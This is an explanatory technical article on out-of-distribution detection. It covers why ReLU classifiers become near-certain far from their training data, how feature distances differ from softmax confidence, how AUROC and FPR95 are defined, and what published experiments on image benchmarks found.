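# Why softmax confidence fails far from the training data, and when feature distances do better

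## What do a classifier's confidence and its feature distances measure?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the classes from labelled examples. A standard network assigns every input to one of the listed classes, even if the input belongs to none of them. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a chest X-ray as a cat or a dog. An input like this X-ray is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different source than the training data, such as a class the training data lacked. OOD detection is the task of identifying these inputs before anyone relies on the label.

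Any trained classifier provides two easily computed signals for detecting inputs unlike its training data. One is its confidence, the probability it assigns to the class it picks. The other is the distance between its internal representation of the input and its representations of the training examples. Neither signal requires training on examples of unfamiliar inputs. The two measure different things, as a small example shows.

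### One image, from pixels to a probability

A network with two classes, cat and dog, receives a photograph of a cat as a list of pixel values, x. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds learned constants, and usually passes each result through a nonlinear function. A classic choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

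The activations in the layer just before the final linear layer are the features, written z or φ(x). The final layer holds one weight vector wₖ and one constant bₖ for each class k, and from these it computes a raw score for the class, the logit:

fₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence.

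Suppose the network has only two features, and the cat photograph yields z = (3, 1). Let the cat weights be (1, 1), the dog weights (0, 1) and both constants zero. The cat logit is 3 + 1 = 4 and the dog logit is 0 + 1 = 1. Since exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and exp(1) ≈ 2.7, the probability of cat is 54.6 / 57.3, or about 95.3%.

Suppose the training cats cluster around (3, 1), and consider an input with features (3, 50). Its logits are 53 and 50. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, which is still 3, so the confidence is still 95.3% even though the features lie 49 units from the center of the cluster. An input with features (6, 1) has logits 7 and 1, so its confidence rises to 99.8%, although it is further from the training cats than a typical cat is. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and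 colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that a standard network's confidence reflects distance from the boundaries between classes, not distance from the training data.

### Which class fits best, and does any class fit?

Softmax confidence measures how strongly a classifier favours one training class over the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a cat-or-dog classifier that is shown a picture of an aeroplane. In training, the network learns features that separate cats from dogs. If the picture activates the features that favour "cat", the network will label it a cat with high confidence, even though it looks like neither animal. The network has no "neither" option and its two probabilities must sum to 1, so its confidence can never fall below 50%.

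*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) expresses the softmax output as the probability of a class given the input and given that the input belongs to one of the known classes. Softmax assumes the second condition holds. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015), an early attempt to remove that assumption, shows a photograph of rocks that a network classified as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish that it classified as a hammerhead shark. Bendale and Boult write that putting a threshold on confidence amounts to "rejecting uncertain predictions, rather than rejecting unknown classes."

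An ordinary input can also get low confidence. A photograph of a cat and a dog is nothing unusual for this network, but its confidence should be low because two labels fit. In ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues found that images with several valid labels had much higher average uncertainty than other images. A detector that flags low confidence will flag many of these multi-label images.

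Liu and colleagues derive a prediction that takes both questions into account. If nothing is known about the labels of inputs from outside the training domain, the prediction with the best worst case is a mixture. It adds the classifier's own probabilities, weighted by the chance that the input comes from the training domain, to equal probabilities for all classes, weighted by the remaining chance. Suppose a two-class network reports 95.3% cat, but there is only a 10% chance that the input is a pet photograph. The mixture gives 0.1 × 0.953 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 54.5%. Softmax does not provide the 10%, so it has to come from another source.

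The natural candidate is a feature distance, which measures how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. Li and colleagues argue that this too differs from asking whether the input comes from another source. For example, a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may have no feature that separates aeroplanes from cats and dogs. The objection is correct about definitions, but only experiments can show how often inputs from another source have features close to those of the training examples, or the reverse.

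### Far in pixels and far in features

"Far" can refer to distance in input space or in feature space. Distance in input space is measured between the pixels of two images, and distance in feature space is measured between the feature vectors φ(x) that the network computes from them.

The two distances can disagree badly. Shift a photograph of a striped cat sideways by a few pixels and many pixel values change a lot, while the features of a good classifier should hardly move. Adversarial images show the reverse. These are pictures that someone has altered almost invisibly in order to change the label, and Bendale and Boult give the example of a hammerhead shark that a network classifies as a scuba diver after such a change. In pixels it is next door to the original. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*,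 likewise note that a sample can deviate little in raw pixels and a great deal in a learned representation. Bendale and Boult concluded that the risk of labelling unfamiliar inputs should be measured in feature space. (The vector they measured has one entry per class, so strictly speaking it consists of logits.)

Nothing in ordinary training makes the features keep track of distances between inputs. ReLU alone can erase them: if a unit receives −1 for one image and −100 for another, it outputs 0 for both. Liu and colleagues state what a faithful mapping would have to satisfy, for some positive constants L₁ and L₂ and any two inputs:

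L₁ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Here ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is a meaningful difference between the inputs, such as a difference in content, rather than a raw pixel count. The right-hand inequality prevents trivial changes to an input from changing its features much. The left-hand inequality prevents clearly different inputs from having the same features, but a standard network isn't guaranteed to satisfy it. An image can therefore be far from the training data even when its features are close to those of the training data. The theorem that ReLU networks can become almost certain far from the training data is about distance in input space, while distance-based scores use distance in feature space.

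### From a score to a detector

A familiarity score s(x) is a number meant to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data. Logit-based scores, such as softmax confidence and the largest logit, use only the logits. Distance-based scores compare features. One example is the negative distance from the input's feature vector to the nearest class mean, where a class mean is the average feature vector of that class's training examples. The Mahalanobis distance refines this by measuring distance in each direction in units of the features' spread in that direction.

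To turn a score into a detector one picks a threshold λ, accepts an input if s(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. Judging the result by plain accuracy is a mistake, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain. If 99 inputs in 100 are familiar, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore report other measures, chiefly AUROC and FPR95. Ten made-up confidence scores from the cat-or-dog network will do to define them:

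| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five pet photographs | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.88, 0.60 |
| Five foreign images | 0.98, 0.80, 0.72, 0.55, 0.51 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, with a tie counting as half. The five pet photographs and five foreign images form 25 pairs. From left to right, the pet photographs score higher than 5, 4, 4, 4 and 2 of the foreign images, a total of 19 pairs, so the AUROC is 19/25 = 0.76. Chance level is 0.5, and a value of 1 would mean that every pet photograph scored higher than every foreign image.

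FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With only five pet photographs, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, which puts λ at 0.60. It then also accepts three of the five foreign images (0.98, 0.80 and 0.72), so FPR95 is 60%.

If the one awkward pet photograph scored 0.90 instead of 0.60, AUROC would rise modestly, to 0.84, but FPR95 would drop to 20%, because the threshold could move up to 0.88. A few odd but legitimate inputs can therefore largely determine FPR95 while barely changing AUROC. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, points out that AUROC covers every threshold, whereas a deployed detector runs at only one. On its harder tests, different detectors score best on the two measures.

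Papers also differ in which class they count as positive when computing FPR95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) count in-distribution inputs as positive, as above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and *MorphSNN* (2026) count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the ten scores in the table, this version gives 80% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

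### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Foreign inputs can be near-OOD or far-OOD, depending on how closely they resemble the training data. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used set of tests, near-OOD data has new classes but a similar style, while far-OOD data also has an obviously different style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, OpenOOD v1.5 uses other small photographs of objects as near-OOD data and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD data.

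ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that kind of sorting, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that grouping. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore harder more or less by construction.

Softmax confidence need not separate far-OOD images better than near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues report that it reaches an AUROC of 0.76 on near-OOD and 0.85 on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, and 0.88 and 0.91 for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes, the order reverses, with 0.80 on near-OOD and 0.78 on far-OOD images, averaged over three training runs that differed by much less than the gap. The near and far groups are based on image content rather than measured difficulty.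 For CIFAR-100, confidence separated digits and textures, which look nothing like the training photographs, slightly less well than other photographs of objects.

### The softmax baseline

Using confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (ICLR 2017). Their method takes the classifier's largest probability and treats a low value as a warning, so it requires no new training. In their tests on images, text and speech, inputs unlike the training data tended to get lower confidence than inputs similar to it. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average confidence of 72%, and confidence separated these photographs from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.95.

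In the same experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits assigned an average confidence of 91% to random noise. Most real digits scored even higher, so the AUROC was still 0.90. Confidence was therefore usable for ranking inputs, even though it was absurd as a probability. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was more confident about noise (77%) than about photographs of scenes (56%), although noise resembles the training images far less. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* had an average confidence of 93% on words from weblogs, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

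Hendrycks and Gimpel blamed high confidence on the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. This explains why high values are common, but not why they should persist, or even grow, as an input moves away from the training data. The proof of that for ReLU networks came later. Newer networks still have the problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K or adapted to it, and for logit-based scores the average FPR95 was above 60%, meaning the detectors accepted most of the foreign images.

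Hendrycks and Gimpel offered their method as a baseline for others to beat. One of their suggestions for beating it was to use distance, since an example that lies abnormally far from others of its predicted class may be out-of-distribution.

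## Why does a ReLU network become certain as an input moves ever farther away?

Softmax turns gaps between logits into probabilities, so a network's confidence far from its training data depends on how its logits behave there. If an input x to a ReLU network is multiplied by an ever larger number α, each logit eventually changes linearly with α. One logit almost always has a larger slope than the rest, so the gap between it and the others keeps growing and its class ends up with nearly all the probability. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018).

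### Affine pieces

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. For a classifier with K classes, it has the form Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class and a holds one constant per class. A ReLU network consists of affine pieces, although it is not affine as a whole.

The pieces come from the hidden units, the ones between the input and the logits. A unit is "on" if it receives a positive number and "off" if ReLU sets its output to zero. With one hidden layer, the logits are

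f(x) = W₂ S (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ hold the constants, and S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Inputs that switch on the same units share the same S, so for all of them the formula multiplies out to the same Vx + a, with V = W₂SW₁ and a = W₂Sb₁ + b₂. A deeper network has one such S for each hidden layer and multiplies out in the same way.

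A linear region is the set of inputs that share one pattern of on and off units. The proof uses two properties of these regions.

The proof requires only that the number of activation patterns be finite, and a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N. *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (2020) derives this bound from the geometry of hyperplanes. With just 100 units, it allows about 10³⁰ patterns. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that the maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers if each layer is wider than the input.

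Each region is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A unit in the first layer is on where w · x + b is positive, which is one side of a hyperplane. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the number that reaches each second-layer unit is an affine function of x, so that unit too is on along one side of a hyperplane. This continues through the layers. A region is therefore an intersection of N half-spaces, and every intersection of half-spaces is convex. (Points on a boundary belong to the regions on both sides, whose formulas agree there.)

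Hein and colleagues note that the same description covers convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

A network with two inputs and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work out by hand. Its features are z₁ = max(0, x₁) and z₂ = max(0, x₂), and its logits are

A = 3z₁ + z₂ − 5

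B = z₁ + 3z₂ − 5

Two hidden units give four patterns, and the four linear regions are the quadrants of the plane:

| Region | Logit A | Logit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | 3x₁ + x₂ − 5 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 5 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 3x₁ − 5 | x₁ − 5 | 2x₁ |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | x₂ − 5 | 3x₂ − 5 | −2x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

### Every ray ends in a single region

For any input x, the points αx with α ≥ 0 form a ray from the origin through x. Hein and colleagues prove (Lemma 3.1) that this ray eventually stays in a single linear region Q, meaning that there is a number α₀ > 0 such that αx lies in Q for every α ≥ α₀.

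To prove this, take any region and collect the values of α ≥ 0 for which αx lies inside it. The region is convex, so it contains every point between any two of its points, and these values therefore form a single interval, which may be empty. Since the regions together fill the input space, their intervals together cover every number from 0 upwards. There are only finitely many intervals, and finitely many intervals of finite length cannot cover a half-line, so at least one has no upper end. Its region is Q, and any positive number in the interval can serve as α₀.

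Hein and colleagues argue by contradiction from the same two facts. Because there are finitely many regions, a ray that kept changing regions forever would eventually have to re-enter one it had left, which is impossible because each region is convex.

In the two-class network, the ray through (2, 1) lies in the first quadrant from the start. If the first feature were max(0, x₁ − 10) instead, its unit would stay off until α = 5, and the ray would cross no boundary after that.

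### Why the confidence tends to 1

Hein and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that if no region's matrix V has two identical rows, then for almost every input x there is a class whose softmax probability at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

By the lemma, V and a stop changing once α reaches α₀. Writing vₖ for the row of V that belongs to class k, the logit of that class is then

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

This is a straight line in α, with slope vₖ · x. Let k be the class with the largest slope. Its lead over any other class j is

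fₖ(αx) − fⱼ(αx) = α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

If no other class has the same slope, (vₖ − vⱼ) · x is positive for every j. Each lead then grows in proportion to α, while the constants stay where they are. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(fₖ) gives

pₖ(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−[fₖ(αx) − fⱼ(αx)]))

where the sum runs over all classes other than k. Every exponential in it shrinks to 0, so pₖ tends to 1.

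The remaining case is a tie, where classes k and j have equal slopes. This happens only if (vₖ − vⱼ) · x = 0. Because the two rows differ, the solutions form a hyperplane through the origin, which has no volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so all ties lie on finitely many hyperplanes. An input drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoids these hyperplanes with probability 1, which is what "almost every" means in the theorem.

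The formula also shows how quickly the confidence rises. Let δ be the smallest difference in slope between class k and any rival, and let c be the largest value of aⱼ − aₖ. In the last region,

pₖ(αx) ≥ 1 − (K − 1) exp(c − αδ)

The missing probability shrinks exponentially. Cutting it by a further factor of ten requires raising α by only about 2.3/δ.

Along the ray α(2, 1), the two-class network has features (2α, α), logits 7α − 5 and 5α − 5, and a gap of 2α:

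| α | Logit A | Logit B | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 65 | 45 | about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Each doubling of α roughly squares the small probability left for B. Dividing both logits by a fixed "temperature" before softmax would make the gap grow more slowly, but it would still grow without limit.

Increasing α eventually moves the input far from the training data. If the longest training input has length M, the distance from αx to the nearest training input is at least α‖x‖ − M. The path doesn't have to start at the origin. It can start at a photograph x₀ and follow x₀ + αd for some direction d, and the same proof works with d in place of x in the slopes.

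The theorem is about certainty, and the label may still be correct. For example, a network that classifies numbers as positive or negative should be more certain about 1,000 than about 1. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar pair of examples for networks that predict a quantity. A ReLU network trained on y = x² between −3 and 3 continues beyond 3 along a line with a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it predicts roughly 27 instead of 36. One trained on y = |x| continues correctly, because the true function is also made of straight pieces. A classifier likewise extends the last linear piece of its logits, and softmax turns the result into near-certainty whether or not that slope is still right so far from the training data.

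### When the confidence does not rise

In the two-class network, inputs along the diagonal α(1, 1) have equal logits at every α, so the confidence stays at 0.5. The words "almost every" exclude ties like this one, and the slightest change of direction breaks the tie. Along α(1.01, 1), the logits differ by 0.02α, so the confidence rises with α and reaches 99.9% at α ≈ 345.

The ray α(−2, −1) is a more serious exception. Both of its inputs are negative, so both features are zero, both logits are −5, and the confidence is 0.5, whatever α is. The same is true along every ray in this quarter of the plane. Here V consists of two identical rows of zeros, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the theorem as stated does not apply to this network. However, the proof uses only the rows of V in the region where the ray ends, so the theorem's conclusion still holds in the other three quadrants.

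When all features are zero, only the final layer's constants determine the probabilities. If those constants were −4 and −5 instead of −5 and −5, the confidence would be 73% everywhere in this quadrant. If several classes share the top row of V and that row is not zero, their constants determine how they split the probability, and the probabilities of all other classes fall to zero. With two such classes out of ten, the confidence would settle at 50% or more. Identical rows below the top one do not affect the limit.

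Hein and colleagues regard the condition as very weak. They find identical rows "hardly imaginable" in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. If one region did have identical rows, the theorem would fail only for inputs in that region. It would fail everywhere only if every region that extends to infinity had identical rows, which they think is impossible unless someone enforces it during training. They write that it is completely open how one could do so.

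They offer this as a judgement, without proof. The available evidence comes from other settings. *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* (2022) considers a randomly drawn network with a single output and n units in its last hidden layer. The probability that the output is constant throughout the region around a given input is at least 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that all n units are off. For n = 2 this is one quarter, the share of the plane that is dead in the two-class network. For n = 512 it is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. This is only a lower bound, so it cannot prove that dead regions are rare, and it applies to random weights rather than trained ones. But it suggests why an example with two features exaggerates the problem.

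Results from a small trained network also support this. The version of the theorem in *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) requires V to have no zero entries. Ulmer and Cinà checked this condition on a classifier for synthetic two-dimensional data, and about 6.3% of the points they plotted violated it, all in one outer region. Wherever all features are zero, as at (−2, −1), all entries of V are zero too, so at most about 6.3% of the plotted points could have been dead in this way.

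Leaky ReLU removes this exception. If the two features multiplied negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, the input α(−2, −1) would have features (−0.02α, −0.01α). The gap would be 0.02α in favour of B, and the confidence would rise slowly, reaching 99.9% at α ≈ 345.

Something close to the dead quadrant occurs with real data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that images which differ more from the training data, for example through rotation or noise, often produce smaller activations in a network's later layers. The constants then dominate the output, and the prediction moves towards the one the network would make without any information about the input. That prediction is usually uncertain. This does not contradict the theorem, because rotating an image or adding noise is different from multiplying every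 pixel by 100, and the paper's mathematical analysis covers only inputs of length at most 1, which excludes inputs that move outward along a ray without limit.

### When only some of the inputs grow

An input can also move far away in just one coordinate, as when a patient's record contains one extreme blood value among many ordinary ones. Ulmer and Cinà showed that letting a single coordinate grow is enough to drive the confidence to 1. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extended the result to any group of coordinates.

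They argue that the coordinates that stay fixed contribute fixed amounts to every unit in the first layer, so one can add those amounts to the layer's constants. This leaves a smaller ReLU network whose only inputs are the growing coordinates, and Theorem 3.1 applies to it.

In the two-class network, suppose x₁ stays at 2 while x₂ increases from 1. The gap A − B is 2(2 − x₂). At x₂ = 1 the network predicts A with 88.1% confidence, at x₂ = 2 the classes tie, and at x₂ = 5 it predicts B with 99.8% confidence. Changing one coordinate is therefore enough to make the network nearly certain, and the predicted class depends on the direction in which the input moves.

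This version needs a slightly stronger condition than the original. The rows of V have to differ in the columns for the growing coordinates. If the logits were 3z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + z₂, the rows would differ, but increasing x₂ would raise both logits equally and leave the gap at 2z₁. Ulmer and Cinà include this requirement, while Hoffmann and Klein assume only that the rows differ as a whole, which is not quite enough.

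In Hoffmann and Klein's application, the coordinate that grows is time. Their classifier predicts the stage of a patient's dementia from a brain scan and a date. If it was trained on scans from 2005 to 2008 and then receives one from 2025, the scan may look ordinary even though the date is far outside the training range. According to them, the prediction comes close to its limit within a few years of the training period, so α need not be very large.

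### Bounded inputs and smooth activations

The proof lets α grow without limit, which real inputs often cannot do. Image classifiers usually receive pixel values between 0 and 1, and Hein and colleagues point out that Theorem 3.1 does not directly apply to such inputs. (They also scaled up random noise in experiments and always reached high confidence, though most of the results were no longer valid images.)

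Bounding the inputs keeps the confidence below 100%, but not necessarily low. In the two-class network, if x₁ and x₂ must lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 2, so the confidence cannot exceed 88.1%. If all the final-layer weights were five times larger, the largest gap would be 10, and the confidence could reach 99.995% for inputs in the same range.

The theorem also assumes ReLU or another activation function made of straight pieces. Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth function defined as tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results apply to GELU.

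In plain feedforward networks with GELU activations, the confidence still tends to 1. GELU and ReLU never differ by more than about 0.17, so replacing every GELU in a trained network with ReLU, while keeping the weights, changes each output of the first hidden layer by at most that much. The second layer's weights can magnify this change only by a fixed factor, and its activations add at most another 0.17. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so no logit changes by more than some constant, however large the input is. If the gap between two logits grows without limit in the ReLU network, it therefore does so in the GELU network too, and the conclusion of Theorem 3.1 holds for the GELU network whenever it holds for its ReLU counterpart. The argument does not cover layers that rescale the activations, such as layer normalization.

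Measurements by Rocha and colleagues fit this. Of 15 small GELU networks trained on y = x², 14 grew without bound in both directions. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out at zero on the other, but units with weights of opposite sign grow on opposite sides, and a trained network usually has both kinds. In the remaining network, every input weight was positive, so all its units faded to zero on the left, which is the smooth equivalent of the dead quadrant.

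### Networks that become uncertain far away

Far from all its training data, a classifier has no evidence for any class. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) accordingly takes a probability of 1/K for each of the K classes as the desirable limit. An older kind of classifier, the radial basis function (RBF) network, has exactly this limit. Its logits are

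fₖ(x) = Σᵢ cₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ, the coefficients cₖᵢ are learned, and the positive number γ sets how quickly a training input's influence fades with distance. With γ = 1, a training input at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 3 has a weight of about 0.0001. Far from every training input, all the logits are close to zero, so softmax gives every class almost the same probability.

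Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues specifies how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. For each pair of classes k and j, add up |cₖᵢ − cⱼᵢ| over all training inputs, and let C be the largest of these sums. Then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K as soon as

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(C / ln(1 + Kε))

The proof bounds the gap between two logits. Every training input is at least r away, so every exponential is at most exp(−γr²), and

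|fₖ(x) − fⱼ(x)| ≤ C exp(−γr²)

Once r satisfies the condition, the right-hand side is at most ln(1 + Kε). The softmax probability of class k is 1 / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ − fₖ). This sum has K terms, each between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε. The probability is therefore at most (1 + Kε)/K = 1/K + ε. It is at least 1/(K(1 + Kε)), which is no less than 1/K − ε because 1/(1 + t) ≥ 1 − t for positive t.

With ten classes, γ = 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.01, ln(1 + Kε) = ln 1.1 ≈ 0.0953. The ratio C / 0.0953 is about 1,049, its logarithm is about 6.96, and the square root of that is about 2.64. For any input more than 2.64 units from every training input, the network therefore gives each class a probability between 9% and 11%. Allowing much larger coefficients, with C = 1,000,000, increases that distance only to about 4.02.

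A ReLU network computes its logits from weighted sums of its inputs, and those sums keep growing with the inputs. An RBF network instead computes its logits from exponentials that fade as the input gets farther from each training example. Hein and colleagues said that obtaining a guarantee comparable to the RBF network's for a class of neural networks was a very important open problem.

The guarantee applies equally to unfamiliar inputs and to legitimate ones that lie far from every training example. The radius is proportional to 1/√γ, so raising γ to 100 would shrink it from 2.64 to 0.264. If the inputs are raw pixels, a new photograph of a cat can easily be farther than that from every cat in the training set, and even shifting a familiar photograph by a few pixels may move it that far. The network would then assign an ordinary cat a probability of about 10% for each of the ten classes.

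## Does the same thing happen with inputs that can actually occur?

For a ReLU network, the theorem applies directly to inputs that can grow almost without limit, such as a date, a sensor reading or a sum of money. A photograph's pixel values usually cannot exceed 1, so multiplying them all by a large enough α produces an invalid image. If the brightest pixel is 0.5, this happens once α exceeds 2.

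Inside the valid range, the logits are still piecewise affine, and the confidence depends on how far one logit gets ahead of the others before the ray leaves that range. A small lead is enough for high confidence. In a ten-class network whose other nine logits are equal, a lead of 5.1 gives 95% confidence and a lead of 9.1 gives 99.9%. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks reach such leads on valid images.

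### Scaled noise, clipped noise and plain noise

Hein and colleagues tested classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each network, they generated 10,000 images of uniform noise, with random pixel values between 0 and 1. They searched for the smallest factor α ≥ 1 by which they could multiply each image to get 99.9% confidence from the network. They also brought scaled images back into the valid range by replacing every value above 1 with 1, and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence.

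| Training data | Median α for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% after projection | Mean confidence on smoothed noise | Mean confidence on its own test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 46.3% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 72.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 61.4% | 75.1% |

The scaled images confirm the theorem, but almost none of them are valid. The largest of the 3,072 random values in a CIFAR-sized image is practically always above 0.99, so even slight scaling pushes the image out of range.

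The projected images are valid, but they no longer lie on the ray, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The 10,000 images are also less varied than one might expect. At α = 8.1, projection sets about 88% of the values to 1, which leaves a nearly white image with scattered specks. At α = 28.1, about 96% become 1, and if α kept growing, every noise image would turn into the same white square. The figures for SVHN and the two CIFAR networks therefore show that these networks are almost certain about one kind of nearly blank image. The MNIST figure covers more varied images, since at α = 1.5 two thirds of the values stay below 1.

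For the smoothed-noise column, Hein and colleagues blurred an equal mix of random pixels and shuffled training images, then stretched the contrast to fill the valid range. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence was higher on this noise (82.5%) than on photographs from CIFAR-100 (76.4%) or of classrooms (73.8%), although noise resembles the training data less. Confidence separated the noise from CIFAR-10 test images with an AUROC of 0.83. On MNIST the AUROC was 0.998, so nearly all of the smoothed noise could be rejected by its confidence, even though the same network needed the least scaling to reach certainty on uniform noise.

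A deliberate search finds much worse cases. Hein and colleagues started from the smoothed noise and changed each pixel by up to 0.3, in 200 steps, to raise the confidence as far as possible. The mean confidence reached 100.0% for all four networks, and the AUROC was at most 0.035, so the networks were more confident about the altered noise than about almost any real test image. Hein and colleagues report that the altered images have no structure resembling the training data. Valid images with near-certain predictions therefore exist close to ordinary noise, even for the MNIST network, whose confidence on the unaltered noise was only 46.3%.

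### Is a brighter image really farther away?

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, object to magnification as a model of unfamiliar inputs and question whether a digit with more intense pixels should count as out-of-distribution. They use "far" to mean images from an unfamiliar dataset with valid pixel values. On such images, softmax confidence achieves AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99, depending on the dataset and the network.

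Their explanation starts from the final layer. If θₖ is the angle between the features z and the weight vector of class k, then

wₖ · z = ‖wₖ‖ ‖z‖ cos θₖ

Two things can lower the confidence: shorter features, and features that point less directly towards any one class. Pearce and colleagues expect both from foreign images. A deep network learns to respond to patterns that separate its training classes, and a foreign image rarely contains those patterns, or contains them in unusual combinations. To make the effect easy to see, they assume that the K weight vectors have equal length and spread out evenly, and that the features make the same angle with all classes but the top one. With weight vectors of length 1, the confidence is then

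p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (cos θ + 1/(K − 1))))

where θ is the angle to the top class. With ten classes, a feature length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give 99.96%. Halving the length reduces this to 94.6%, and lowering the cosine to 0.6 as well reduces it to 79.5%.

The even spread of the final-layer weights matters for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues froze these weights in various arrangements in a small digit classifier and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but the classifier separated digits from pictures of clothing well only when the final-layer weights were evenly spread or were trained along with the rest of the network.

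To test more than a few chosen datasets, they also shrank MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, which allows 2⁸¹ possible images, and drew 2²⁷ of them (about 134 million) at random. The images that received the most confidence were noisy but contained digit-like strokes. This supports the idea that the network responds mainly to familiar patterns, but random sampling is a weak way to find exceptions. On MNIST, the search by Hein and colleagues found images that had no such strokes and still received essentially full confidence.

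Pearce and colleagues estimated how much of softmax's failure on ordinary foreign images comes from the kind of extrapolation in the theorem. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as foreign images. A score based on the spread of the class probabilities had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a score based on how densely training examples fill the region around an input's features had 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to foreign images whose features lie away from the training examples but in regions where softmax is confident, and the remaining 7.4 points to 100% to foreign images whose features overlap with those of training images.

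The balance between extrapolation and overlap varied widely. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, extrapolation accounted for a loss of 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5. For CIFAR-100, extrapolation accounted for about 2 points and overlap for 17.5. Both estimates are rough. The extrapolation estimate also includes the effect of training images that deserve low confidence because their classes look alike, and the overlap estimate includes any error in the density estimate. Even so, extrapolation seems to explain less than half of the average loss on these benchmarks.

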